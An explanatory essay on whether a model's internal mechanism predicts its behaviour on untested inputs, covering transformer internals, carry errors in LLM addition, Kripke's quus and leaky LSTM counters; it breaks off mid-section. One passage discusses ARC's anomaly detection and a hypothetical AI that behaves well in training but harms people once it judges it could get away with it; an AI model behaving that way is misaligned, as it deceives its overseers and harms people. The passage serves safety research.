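# Why the same internal mechanism can behave differently on new inputs, and why different mechanisms can behave the same

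## What does it mean for a model to use the same mechanism on two inputs?

A neural network is a program that computes outputs from inputs by arithmetic on a very large collection of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights from examples. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. Developers test a model on a finite set of inputs before releasing it. Users then give it inputs that nobody tested, and the developers want to know whether the test results hold for those too.

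Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, seems to offer a way to find out. Researchers look for the *mechanism* behind a behaviour, meaning the internal steps by which a network turns a kind of input into an output. Once they know the mechanism, they can check whether it also runs on an untested input. The reasoning is that if the model did well on the tested inputs, A, and handles the untested inputs, B, with the same mechanism, it will do as well on B.

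According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a safety evaluation whose results are to apply beyond the test needs a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and grounds for thinking that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model and not just an ability to pass the test. Evidence about the model's internal mechanism is meant to supply those grounds. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes benchmarks that would check whether a model's internal computations stay consistent with the intended mechanism as conditions change. The paper does not claim that present tools are good enough for guarantees.

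The best-known version in AI safety is in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Suppose a model predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In a trusted set of examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. ARC would like to find the explanation of that regularity inside the model, the "normal reason", and then check whether it still applies to each new prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes, so the method should raise an alarm.

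Two separate claims are implicit in this plan. The *sufficiency claim* is that the same mechanism guarantees equally good behaviour, and the *necessity claim* is that a different mechanism means different behaviour. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a common assumption that combines the two, which is that a model succeeds at generalising if and only if it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task. An alarm like ARC's fails to go off when a familiar mechanism produces a bad result, where the sufficiency claim is false, and goes off for a harmless unfamiliar mechanism where the necessity claim is false.

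### An odometer and two clocks

Both claims are false for some ordinary machines, such as a mechanical odometer with five number wheels. The rightmost wheel advances one digit per mile, and whenever a wheel passes from 9 to 0, it pushes the wheel on its left forward by one. The odometer shows the correct distance up to 99,999 miles. On the next mile, every wheel passes from 9 to 0 by the same rule, but the leftmost wheel has no other wheel to push, so the display reads 00000.

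No gear slipped. The steps are the ones that turned 00999 into 01000. After $n$ miles the odometer shows

$$n \bmod 100{,}000,$$

the remainder when 100,000 divides $n$, and for every $n$ below 100,000 that remainder is simply $n$. The distances from 0 to 99,999 are the odometer's *operating range*, the set of inputs on which a mechanism gives the intended result. Someone who checked the display at every one of the first 90,000 miles would find no error, and someone who watched the gears at mile 100,000 would find nothing unusual. So much for sufficiency as a general law.

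Now put a pendulum clock and a quartz clock on the same shelf. The pendulum clock counts swings, each of which takes

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

seconds for small swings of a pendulum of length $L$ under gravity $g$. The quartz clock counts the vibrations of a crystal, usually 32,768 per second. They share no working part that keeps time, yet they agree all day, which disposes of necessity. Their agreement has a range of its own, though. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, each swing takes about 2.4 times as long, and after an hour the pendulum clock has advanced by less than 25 minutes while the quartz clock is still right.

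Networks can resemble the clocks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on another kind of string, different groups of networks followed different rules.

"Behaves the same" can mean *gives the same output* or *gives an equally correct output*. When comparing two mechanisms on a single input, it is natural to ask whether their outputs match. Matching outputs can both be wrong, like the times on two clocks that nobody reset for summer time. When comparing two inputs, it is usually more useful to ask whether both outputs are correct, because 44 + 22 and 44 + 23, for example, should give different answers. Outputs can also match when only one is correct. A five-digit odometer shows 00000 at both mile 0 and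 mile 100,000, but that reading is correct only at mile 0.

### How a transformer produces its next word

Most large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, typically dozens of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents what happens there as a running sum. Each token position has a vector called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to it:

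$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}.$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f^{l}$ is what its feed-forward layer adds. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

An *attention head* copies information between positions. From the residual stream at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. To update position $i$, the head compares that position's query with the key of each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The match between them is the *attention score*,

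$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the weights decide how much of each value the head copies:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

With three positions and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The weights always add up to 1, and none is ever exactly zero. A layer has many heads running in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs before the result enters the residual stream.

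The *feed-forward layer* works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the original size. The entries of the larger vector are the layer's *units*, or neurons.

Most current models rescale the residual stream before each of these blocks takes it as input. The classic form of this step is *layer normalisation*:

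$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that the network learns, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If every entry of $x$ doubles, $x-\mu$ and $\sigma$ double as well and the result stays the same. A component downstream therefore receives the pattern of the vector and hardly anything about its overall size.

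After the last layer, one more normalisation and one more matrix turn the residual stream at the final position into *logits*, one number for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program that runs the model uses them to pick a token. All this makes up one *forward pass*, which yields one token. To write a sentence, the model repeats the forward pass with each new token added to the input.

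### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers often draw a transformer as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers. Arrows run from each component to those that take in its output from the residual stream. A *circuit* is a subset of these components and connections that largely reproduces one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this definition depends on the method, because a different way of choosing connections or of scoring how well the subset does can give a different circuit.

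The simplest way to learn whether a component matters is *ablation*. The experimenter removes the component's output, or replaces it with zeros, an average, or its value on another input, and sees what changes. If the answer stays the same, the component may still normally contribute to it, because other components can compensate. For example, backup heads take over when the heads that normally perform a function are removed.

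*Activation patching* is more exact and takes three forward passes. The experimenter runs the model on "44 + 22 =" and on "44 − 22 =", storing the internal values each time. In the third pass, the model runs on the addition again, but with one component's value replaced by its value from the subtraction. If the answer moves from 66 towards 22, that component carries information about which operation to perform. Patching from the addition into the subtraction tests whether the component is enough to change the answer from 22 to 66.

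Experimenters call inputs *in-distribution* if they are like those used in training or testing, and *out-of-distribution* if they differ from them in some stated way. The difference has to be stated because any new input resembles the old ones in some ways and not in others. In one task used by Huang and colleagues, the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. One out-of-distribution version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. The comparison of numbers is the same, so a model with a systematic method should still answer correctly, but changes of this sort lowered accuracy.

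### Same weights, same components, same algorithm

With these tools in hand, "the same mechanism" can still mean at least three things.

Using the same mechanism might mean using the same weights. A trained model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, and every input passes through the same layers, so by this definition any two inputs share a mechanism, even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. This definition is therefore useless for predicting whether a model that succeeds on one input will succeed on another, since the same argument would prove that a model that passes one test passes them all.

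Using the same mechanism on two inputs might mean using the same active components. Nearly every component computes something on every input, so "active" has to mean that the component affects the particular answer, which patching can measure. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each model, they used a fast approximation to patching to find the 1% of feed-forward units that mattered most in each format. They then measured each language's overlap with digits by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.145 for English, so roughly a quarter of the units in each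 set were common to both. It was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, so the three languages ranked in the same order by overlap as by accuracy.

De Varda and colleagues found that when a model barely engaged its digit circuit on a single sum in words, it almost always got the sum wrong. When it did engage the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed. So for these models, sharing components was nearly necessary for a right answer, but not sufficient. They offer no theory of why. One plausible reason is that the models had no other good way of adding. If so, sharing wouldn't be nearly necessary in a network that had another good way. They also make clear that they measured whether the same units took part, which can't show whether the units carried out the same procedure.

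On the third reading, two inputs share a mechanism if the network applies the same algorithm to both, whichever components carry it out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components implementing them changed. It concludes that the level at which one describes a mechanism is itself a hypothesis to test. The formal tool for testing claims about algorithms is causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple algorithm predicts the effects of interventions inside a network.

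There is no agreed standard for how much two computations can differ and still count as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in different models might correspond, including their function and their position in the network. Two circuits can match in some of these ways but not others.

The choice of reading matters a good deal in the case that most worries safety researchers. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Mark Xu of ARC described an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training it always finds that it couldn't, so it behaves well, but one day in deployment it finds that it could. The weights are the same in both cases, the active components may well be the same, and one could fairly say that the algorithm is too, since the AI always checks and then acts on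 the result. ARC still hopes to count these as two different mechanisms. On the training data, the model's outputs vary because its beliefs vary while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas in deployment the decision itself changes. Whether an alarm would catch this AI depends on making that finer distinction precise, and ARC says it doesn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation for doing so.

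Of the three readings, "same algorithm" makes the sufficiency claim most plausible, but the odometer is still a counterexample. One could object that the odometer never had the correct algorithm, because it counts miles modulo 100,000 and the correct algorithm counts miles. That is true if "correct" means correct on every input, but then a model that applies a correct algorithm to B is right about B by definition, and no amount of testing on A can show that it has such an algorithm. Tests can show that an algorithm is correct on everything tested, but the odometer's algorithm meets that standard and still gives the wrong mileage at 100,000 miles.

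*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives a better argument for the other half. Parity is the task of saying whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A model that learned a separate algorithm for each string length would run out of capacity at some length and fail on longer strings. Reusing one method is therefore necessary for success at every length. But the argument gives no reason to think that a reused method will succeed at every length. The odometer, for example, reuses its method perfectly and still fails.

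A shared mechanism can still be evidence that a model will succeed on a new input. Huang and colleagues tried to predict which of a model's answers were correct by checking whether the internal variables of its known solution still played the same role on the new input. They scored each prediction method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Their best method raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is roughly what we would expect if sharing a mechanism made success more likely but didn't guarantee it.

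## Why does a method that adds small numbers fail on larger ones?

Addition is a good test of the sufficiency claim because anyone can check the answers, and sums can get longer while the rule for adding stays the same. Language models become less accurate as the numbers grow, although a model that adds two-digit numbers by a correct method and applies the same method to fifty-digit numbers should get both right. In several cases, researchers have worked out how a method that does well on short sums produces the errors on long ones.

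The school method works from right to left. Call the units column 0, the tens column 1 and so on. Let $t_i$ be the sum of the digits in column $i$, and $c_i$ the carry into that column, with $c_0 = 0$. The answer's digit $s_i$ and the next carry are

$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Language models normally write the answer from left to right, so they must work out the carry into the leading column before writing any digits to its right. That carry may start in the units and pass through every column in between, as in 999 + 1. Writing the units first would remove this difficulty because, as *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, each carry then follows from the column just finished.

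### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models make do with an estimate. To write a digit, the model takes into account only the next column to the right. It ignores whatever carry enters that column, which for $k$ numbers can be anything from 0 to $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$. The estimated carry is therefore one of two values:

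$$c_i^{\text{low}} = \lfloor t_{i-1}/10 \rfloor \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_i^{\text{high}} = \lfloor (t_{i-1} + c_{\max})/10 \rfloor.$$

If the two values agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the heuristic picks one at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens column adds up to 13. With two numbers $c_{\max}$ is 1, so a carry from the units could raise that to 14. Both totals carry 1 to the hundreds, so the heuristic correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit is 4 if the units carry and 3 if they don't. They do carry, since 7 + 5 = 12, and the sum is 402, but the heuristic doesn't use the units digits, so it picks 3 or 4 with equal chance. With four numbers $c_{\max}$ is 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3, and the heuristic picks 8 or 9 with equal chance as the first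 digit of the sum, which is 901.

The idea came from probing, or training a simple classifier to predict a quantity from a network's internal values. Baeumel and colleagues probed Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write one digit per token, just before each wrote the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes predicted the hundreds digit well, and the tens digit notably better than the units digit. Their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing.

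The researchers then wrote five sets of 100 sums, one for each way carries can affect the hundreds. Accuracy on the first digit was as follows.

| Carries | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| From units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| From units through tens to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| From tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
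| None, but the tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

Both models have trouble exactly where the tens add up to 9, but some information about the units column must still be reaching the first digit. The models do better there than random guessing would, and always leaving out the carry would have given 0% on the third row and 100% on the fifth.

The paper's main prediction is that the heuristic gets the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time, compared with actual scores of 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. This prediction is too high for random digits because it treats the 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. In fact, 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the heuristic must guess at random between two answers one time in ten, and the prediction should be 95%. With four numbers, a column is ambiguous if its sum ends in 7,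 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time, so the prediction should be 85% rather than the paper's 87.8%. Gemma's two-number score is above the corrected 95%, as one would expect of a model that does better than chance on ambiguous columns.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account that explains why models beat it. They studied Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. In their account the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, to which every column on the right contributes, each with a tenth of the weight of the one before:

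$$\Phi_i = \frac{t_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{t_{i-2}}{100} + \cdots$$

Rounding $\Phi_i$ down gives the true carry. In the hundreds column, $\Phi_i$ is 1.40 for 147 + 293 but 1.02 for 147 + 255. It is 3.01 in the four-number example, so the last two values are just above a whole number. If the model's estimate of $\Phi_i$ is slightly noisy, it will often fall below the whole number in those two cases and almost never in the first. Qwen3-4B's errors did cluster near whole numbers, and the best fit put the noise at a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the estimate would fall below 1 about 34% of the time when the true value is 1.02. Averaged over all possible units columns, tens digits that sum to 9 would yield the right carry about 73% of the time. This is close to what Mistral and Gemma achieved, although nobody has fitted the noise for those two.

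Wen and colleagues also pushed the model's internal vector in the direction of a higher carry. This changed the digit, and sums near a whole number needed a smaller push. So "one-digit lookahead" is probably best read as a rough description of a calculation in which distant columns have too little effect to be distinguished from noise.

Adding more numbers makes carries harder to predict, and accuracy falls quickly. Baeumel and colleagues tested the models on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers, with 5,000 sums for each count. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral got 93% of the two-number sums entirely right, 42% of the four-number sums and none of the eleven-number sums. Gemma fell from 97% to 38% to 0%, and Llama-3-8B from 99% to 60% to 1%. Carries can't explain all of these errors, because no carry enters the units digit, and in the four-number sums Mistral got that digit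 right only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%. The heuristic predicts accuracy on the first digit much better. With one worked example, that accuracy stayed close to the heuristic's predictions, dropping somewhat below them for eight or more numbers.

Llama-3 scored 99% or more on all five sets of sums in the table. It writes up to three digits as a single token, so it produces the hundreds, tens and units of a three-digit sum together. Six-digit sums take two tokens, and the same error appeared at the boundary between them. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through hundreds digits that added up to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

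Accuracy can fall as numbers get longer even if the mechanism stays the same. A model that followed the heuristic exactly would add two $d$-digit numbers correctly with probability $0.95^{d-1}$, because it would have a 5% chance of guessing wrong in each column above the units. Its accuracy would be 95% for two digits, 63% for ten and 8% for fifty.

### Sums of up to a hundred digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) ran the corresponding experiment on six leading models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B. They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model for only the sum. Every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits.

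Two kinds of error were especially common. In a *misalignment*, the model adds as if it had shifted one number sideways. For example, the sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it began with those digits. In a *close-carry error*, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into that column. Together, these account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Claude's were mostly close-carry errors, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were mostly misalignments.

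Close carries include columns like 5 + 5, where looking one column ahead is enough to determine the carry. An error there is evidence against the strict lookahead heuristic, but it fits the noisy estimate of Wen and colleagues because the carry potential is only just above 1.

About one column in five is a close carry. Suppose a model gets each of them wrong with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability

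$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 5%, a model should get a ten-digit sum, with about two close carries, right 90% of the time, and a hundred-digit sum, with about twenty, right 36% of the time. To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically 75 digits long. They set $p$ from each model's error rate, then counted how many close carries the model got through before its first mistake. The observed pattern was often near the predicted one, and nearest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry.

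Accuracy can fall faster with length than a constant $p$ predicts, though. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on addition without tools and on other repetitive tasks, such as shifting every letter of a string by one. If each step had a fixed and independent chance of error, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. In all 19 combinations of model and task it fell faster than that, staying nearly perfect up to some length and then collapsing. Hou and colleagues leave the cause open. The two results are compatible if $p$, the chance of error at each step, is roughly constant within a sum but higher in longer sums, an increase that a test at about one length can't detect.

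Longer sums aren't always harder. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three from the left, so 1,234,567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the short token at the end seems to make misalignment more likely. The errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o also suggest that tokenization contributes to misalignment, since both models group digits in threes and most often shifted a number by three places. A model may therefore add reliably at some lengths but not at lengths between them, and a developer who tested GPT-5 on 30 and 60 digits could overestimate its accuracy on 31.

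Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of the errors, because it then usually computed the sum with a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

Newer tests on open models show the same decline. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three checkpoints from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The checkpoints got 97.7% to 99.6% of two-digit sums right and fewer at four and six digits.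 Sums in which a carry ran through every column were the easiest, with accuracy of 96.8% or more. The hardest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, had digits that suggested a long chain of carries without forming one. The difficulty for these models is evidently in telling a real chain from a near miss, rather than in long chains themselves.

### A network that has seen every two-digit sum

A model can fail to add longer numbers even when its training included every combination of digits and carries that column addition uses. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they still failed on three-digit numbers. Column addition has only 200 local rules, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry, and the training set contained all of them. The failure had several causes, each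 of which became visible only after Shintani had fixed the one before.

The first obstacle was how the sums were laid out. A one-layer network got 92% of sums right when they were written like 49+07=056. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. Training on both layouts raised it to 44%, but the network still failed on sums with numbers of 100 or more.

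The networks turned out to use the hundreds digit as a carry flag. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens carry and 0 if they don't, so a network that follows this rule gets that digit right on every training example. On 241 + 320, the same rule gives 0 where the answer needs 5. Shintani found that the networks' outputs strongly favored the flag digit over the true one. Extra training on sums where the two digits differ reversed this, but an equal amount of repeated old data did not. Shintani inferred the flag from outputs, logits and attention, without tracing the full circuit.

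Even then, the networks often got the upper digits right and the lower ones wrong. Training them on the lower digits, given correct upper digits, raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries, compared with 31% to 42% for a control group. In a larger two-layer version, when the upper digits were correct, nearly all the remaining errors were in the tens digit. These networks are very small, and a large model may fail in a different order. But they show that a network can be trained on every local rule of addition and still learn a method that stops working at 100.

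### Numbers as positions on dials

Some models represent numbers in a way that builds in such a limit. The representation works like a dial with $T$ marks, on which the number $n$ sits at the angle $2\pi n/T$. The dial shows the remainder, or *residue*, of $n$ after division by $T$. With $T = 10$ that is the last digit, and with $T = 2$ it is whether $n$ is odd or even. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. Small networks trained only on modular addition, where sums wrap round as on a clock, also represent numbers this way.

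Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found dials with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the internal values from the month question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 feed-forward units, about 0.2% of those in their layer, perform the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

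Every one of these periods divides 100, so 14 and 114 sit at the same place on all six dials:

$$\frac{2\pi \cdot 114}{T} = \frac{2\pi \cdot 14}{T} + 2\pi \cdot \frac{100}{T},$$

and the last term is a whole number of turns. The dials fix a number only up to multiples of 100, as the odometer does for multiples of 100,000, and the model needs some further signal to tell 14 from 114. In the patching experiment that signal seems to have been missing, because the patch also made 114 more likely, sometimes more likely than 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that sums of months never get large enough for the model to need the hundreds.

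Errors in other models look like the ones dials would produce. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that when gemini-3.7-flash miscounted long lists of whole numbers, its count was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases, and the last digit stayed right. Six other models made no such errors, though most of them were not given lists as long. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong in multiplication, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Both findings concern outputs, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens inside the models.

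A model can compute the right sum internally and still give the wrong answer. In 63% of the cases where Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, patching showed that it had computed the right sum. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for instance, it may reach 30 but fail to convert 30 into June. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on sums of up to 15 digits, with extra training signals that made the last digit of the sum much easier to read off its internal values. The model still failed on longer numbers. Its accuracy was 97.7% within the trained lengths, 26.7% one or two digits beyond them, and 0.1% three or four digits beyond.

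### Was it ever addition?

It's tempting to say that these models add correctly up to a point and then go wrong. One could equally say that they correctly compute something else, which happens to agree with addition on small numbers. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised this puzzle about people in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

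$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a rule called quus, which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus, but under quus the answer to 68 + 57 is 5. Kripke asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

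Barman and colleagues apply the argument to tests of language models. Any finite set of correct answers fits infinitely many rules, and adding longer sums to the test still leaves the set finite. If someone replies that the model has a disposition to add, which covers sums it has never been given, the sceptic will ask how they know it isn't a disposition to quadd. Kripke's own solution is that which answers count as right depends on how members of a community correct one another. Barman and colleagues accept that this settles what the correct answer is, but point out that it doesn't show what in the model produces the answer.

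A more practical reply is that such a system is best described as an idealised rule plus malfunctions. A pocket calculator with a failing battery is still an adding machine, and no one would define a new function to cover its mistakes. The sceptic can object that calling something a malfunction assumes which function the system was meant to compute. If people built the machine to add, their purpose settles which function it was meant to compute. But their purpose alone can't show that "addition plus malfunctions" describes the machine's inner workings, which depends on whether that description predicts its errors.

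Errors on close carries are better described as slips in addition than as a different function. "Addition, with a small chance of a slip wherever a column comes to 9 or 10" is a short description that covers the right answers and many of the wrong ones, and a quus-like function would need a long list of exceptions to do as well. Shintani's network, with its carry flag, had learned a different function, which agreed with addition on all 10,000 sums in its training. Describing it as adding would mean counting a malfunction in the hundreds digit of nearly every three-digit sum, whereas "writes 1 if the tens carry" predicts which digit will appear.

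Barman and colleagues propose a test to separate the two cases. A system that follows the rule but has limited memory or precision should get worse gradually. Without the extra training signals, their Llama-3.2-1B got 94.4% of sums right at up to 15 digits and 0.1% at 16 or 17. A constant rate of slips could not produce such a drop. But the drop doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong function, because it may have learned to add columns but not to line them up in longer numbers. Another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, got no sums right at three or four digits beyond its trained lengths, and 34.2% once the researchers marked each digit's place. The marks contain no information about carrying, so at least part of the problem was finding the columns.

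## What happens when activations leave the range seen in training?

Shintani's network failed on three-digit sums because it had learned a rule other than addition. A network that has learned a suitable formula can also fail because of the numbers the formula is applied to. The network's *activations*, the values it computes between input and output, stay within some range during training, but a longer or larger input can push them outside it. Each component then applies its usual formula to values for which training never corrected its output.

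### Counters that leak

Recurrent networks read one symbol at a time and carry a state from each symbol to the next. In an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997, the state includes memory cells. At symbol $t$ a cell's value becomes

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t.$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new value $\tilde{c}_t$ it adds. Both gates lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1.

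*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) showed how such a cell can count. With both gates at 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ at +1 for every *a* and −1 for every *b*, the cell holds the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s. The network can then check that a row of *a*s is followed by an equally long row of *b*s by testing whether the cell ends at zero.

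The gates get their values from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that approaches 1 without reaching it. A unit is in *saturation* when its output barely changes although its input still does, and this counter depends on saturation to keep its gates close enough to 1. If the forget gate is 0.999 instead, the count after $n$ *a*s is

$$c_n = 1 + 0.999 + \dots + 0.999^{\,n-1} = 1000\,(1 - 0.999^{\,n}).$$

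Its value is about 95 after 100 steps and 632 after 1,000, and it never exceeds 1,000. Rounded to the nearest whole number, it is correct for up to 32 steps.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s, using strings with up to 100 *a*s. It answered correctly up to 256 *a*s, then began to reject strings with equal numbers and accept strings with one *b* too many. They attributed this to gates that were not fully saturated, so that an *a* might add 0.99 to the counter while a *b* subtracted only 0.98. After 100 of each, the counter would be at 1, and it would take another *b* to bring it back to about 0. On 1,000 *a*s followed by 1,000 *b*s, the network gave the wrong answer, but one of its cells still visibly rose and fell as a counter should, so inspecting the cell would have confirmed that the network was counting.

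*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reported LSTMs that recognised balanced brackets perfectly and had cells that tracked the number of open brackets. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten LSTMs the same way, on strings of up to 50 brackets, and tested them on much longer ones. The LSTMs were almost perfect on strings of up to 100 brackets. At 1,000 brackets, they got every string wrong, and the first error came on average around bracket 917. When 500 closing brackets followed 500 opening ones, the LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end, as a leaky counter would by reaching zero too early. On a cursory inspection, only a few of the networks had saturated gates.

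Saturation does harm, however, when the cell outputs its count. An LSTM usually passes the cell's value through tanh, another S-shaped function, which flattens large values. Tanh 1 is 0.762, while tanh 3 is 0.995 and tanh 4 is 0.999. In 32-bit arithmetic, counts of 30 and 40 both become exactly 1. The rest of the network can still distinguish zero from a large count, which is enough for the bracket task, but it can't compare two large counts.

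Large values aren't a problem if training has covered them. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied Mamba-2, a more recent recurrent language model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In one version, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled by token 8,192, and Mamba-2 models predicted text badly beyond the trained length. The researchers trained such models for 500 more steps, about 0.1% of the original training, starting each text from the state left by another text. Recurrent models originally trained on texts of about 2,000 tokens could then handle texts of 128,000, even though the values in Mamba-2's state were larger than before at almost every position.

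### Networks that continue in a straight line

Many feed-forward layers use units called ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$: zero for a negative input, and the input itself for a positive one. With one input and one layer of such units, a network computes

$$f(x) = b + \sum_k v_k \max(0,\, w_k x + b_k).$$

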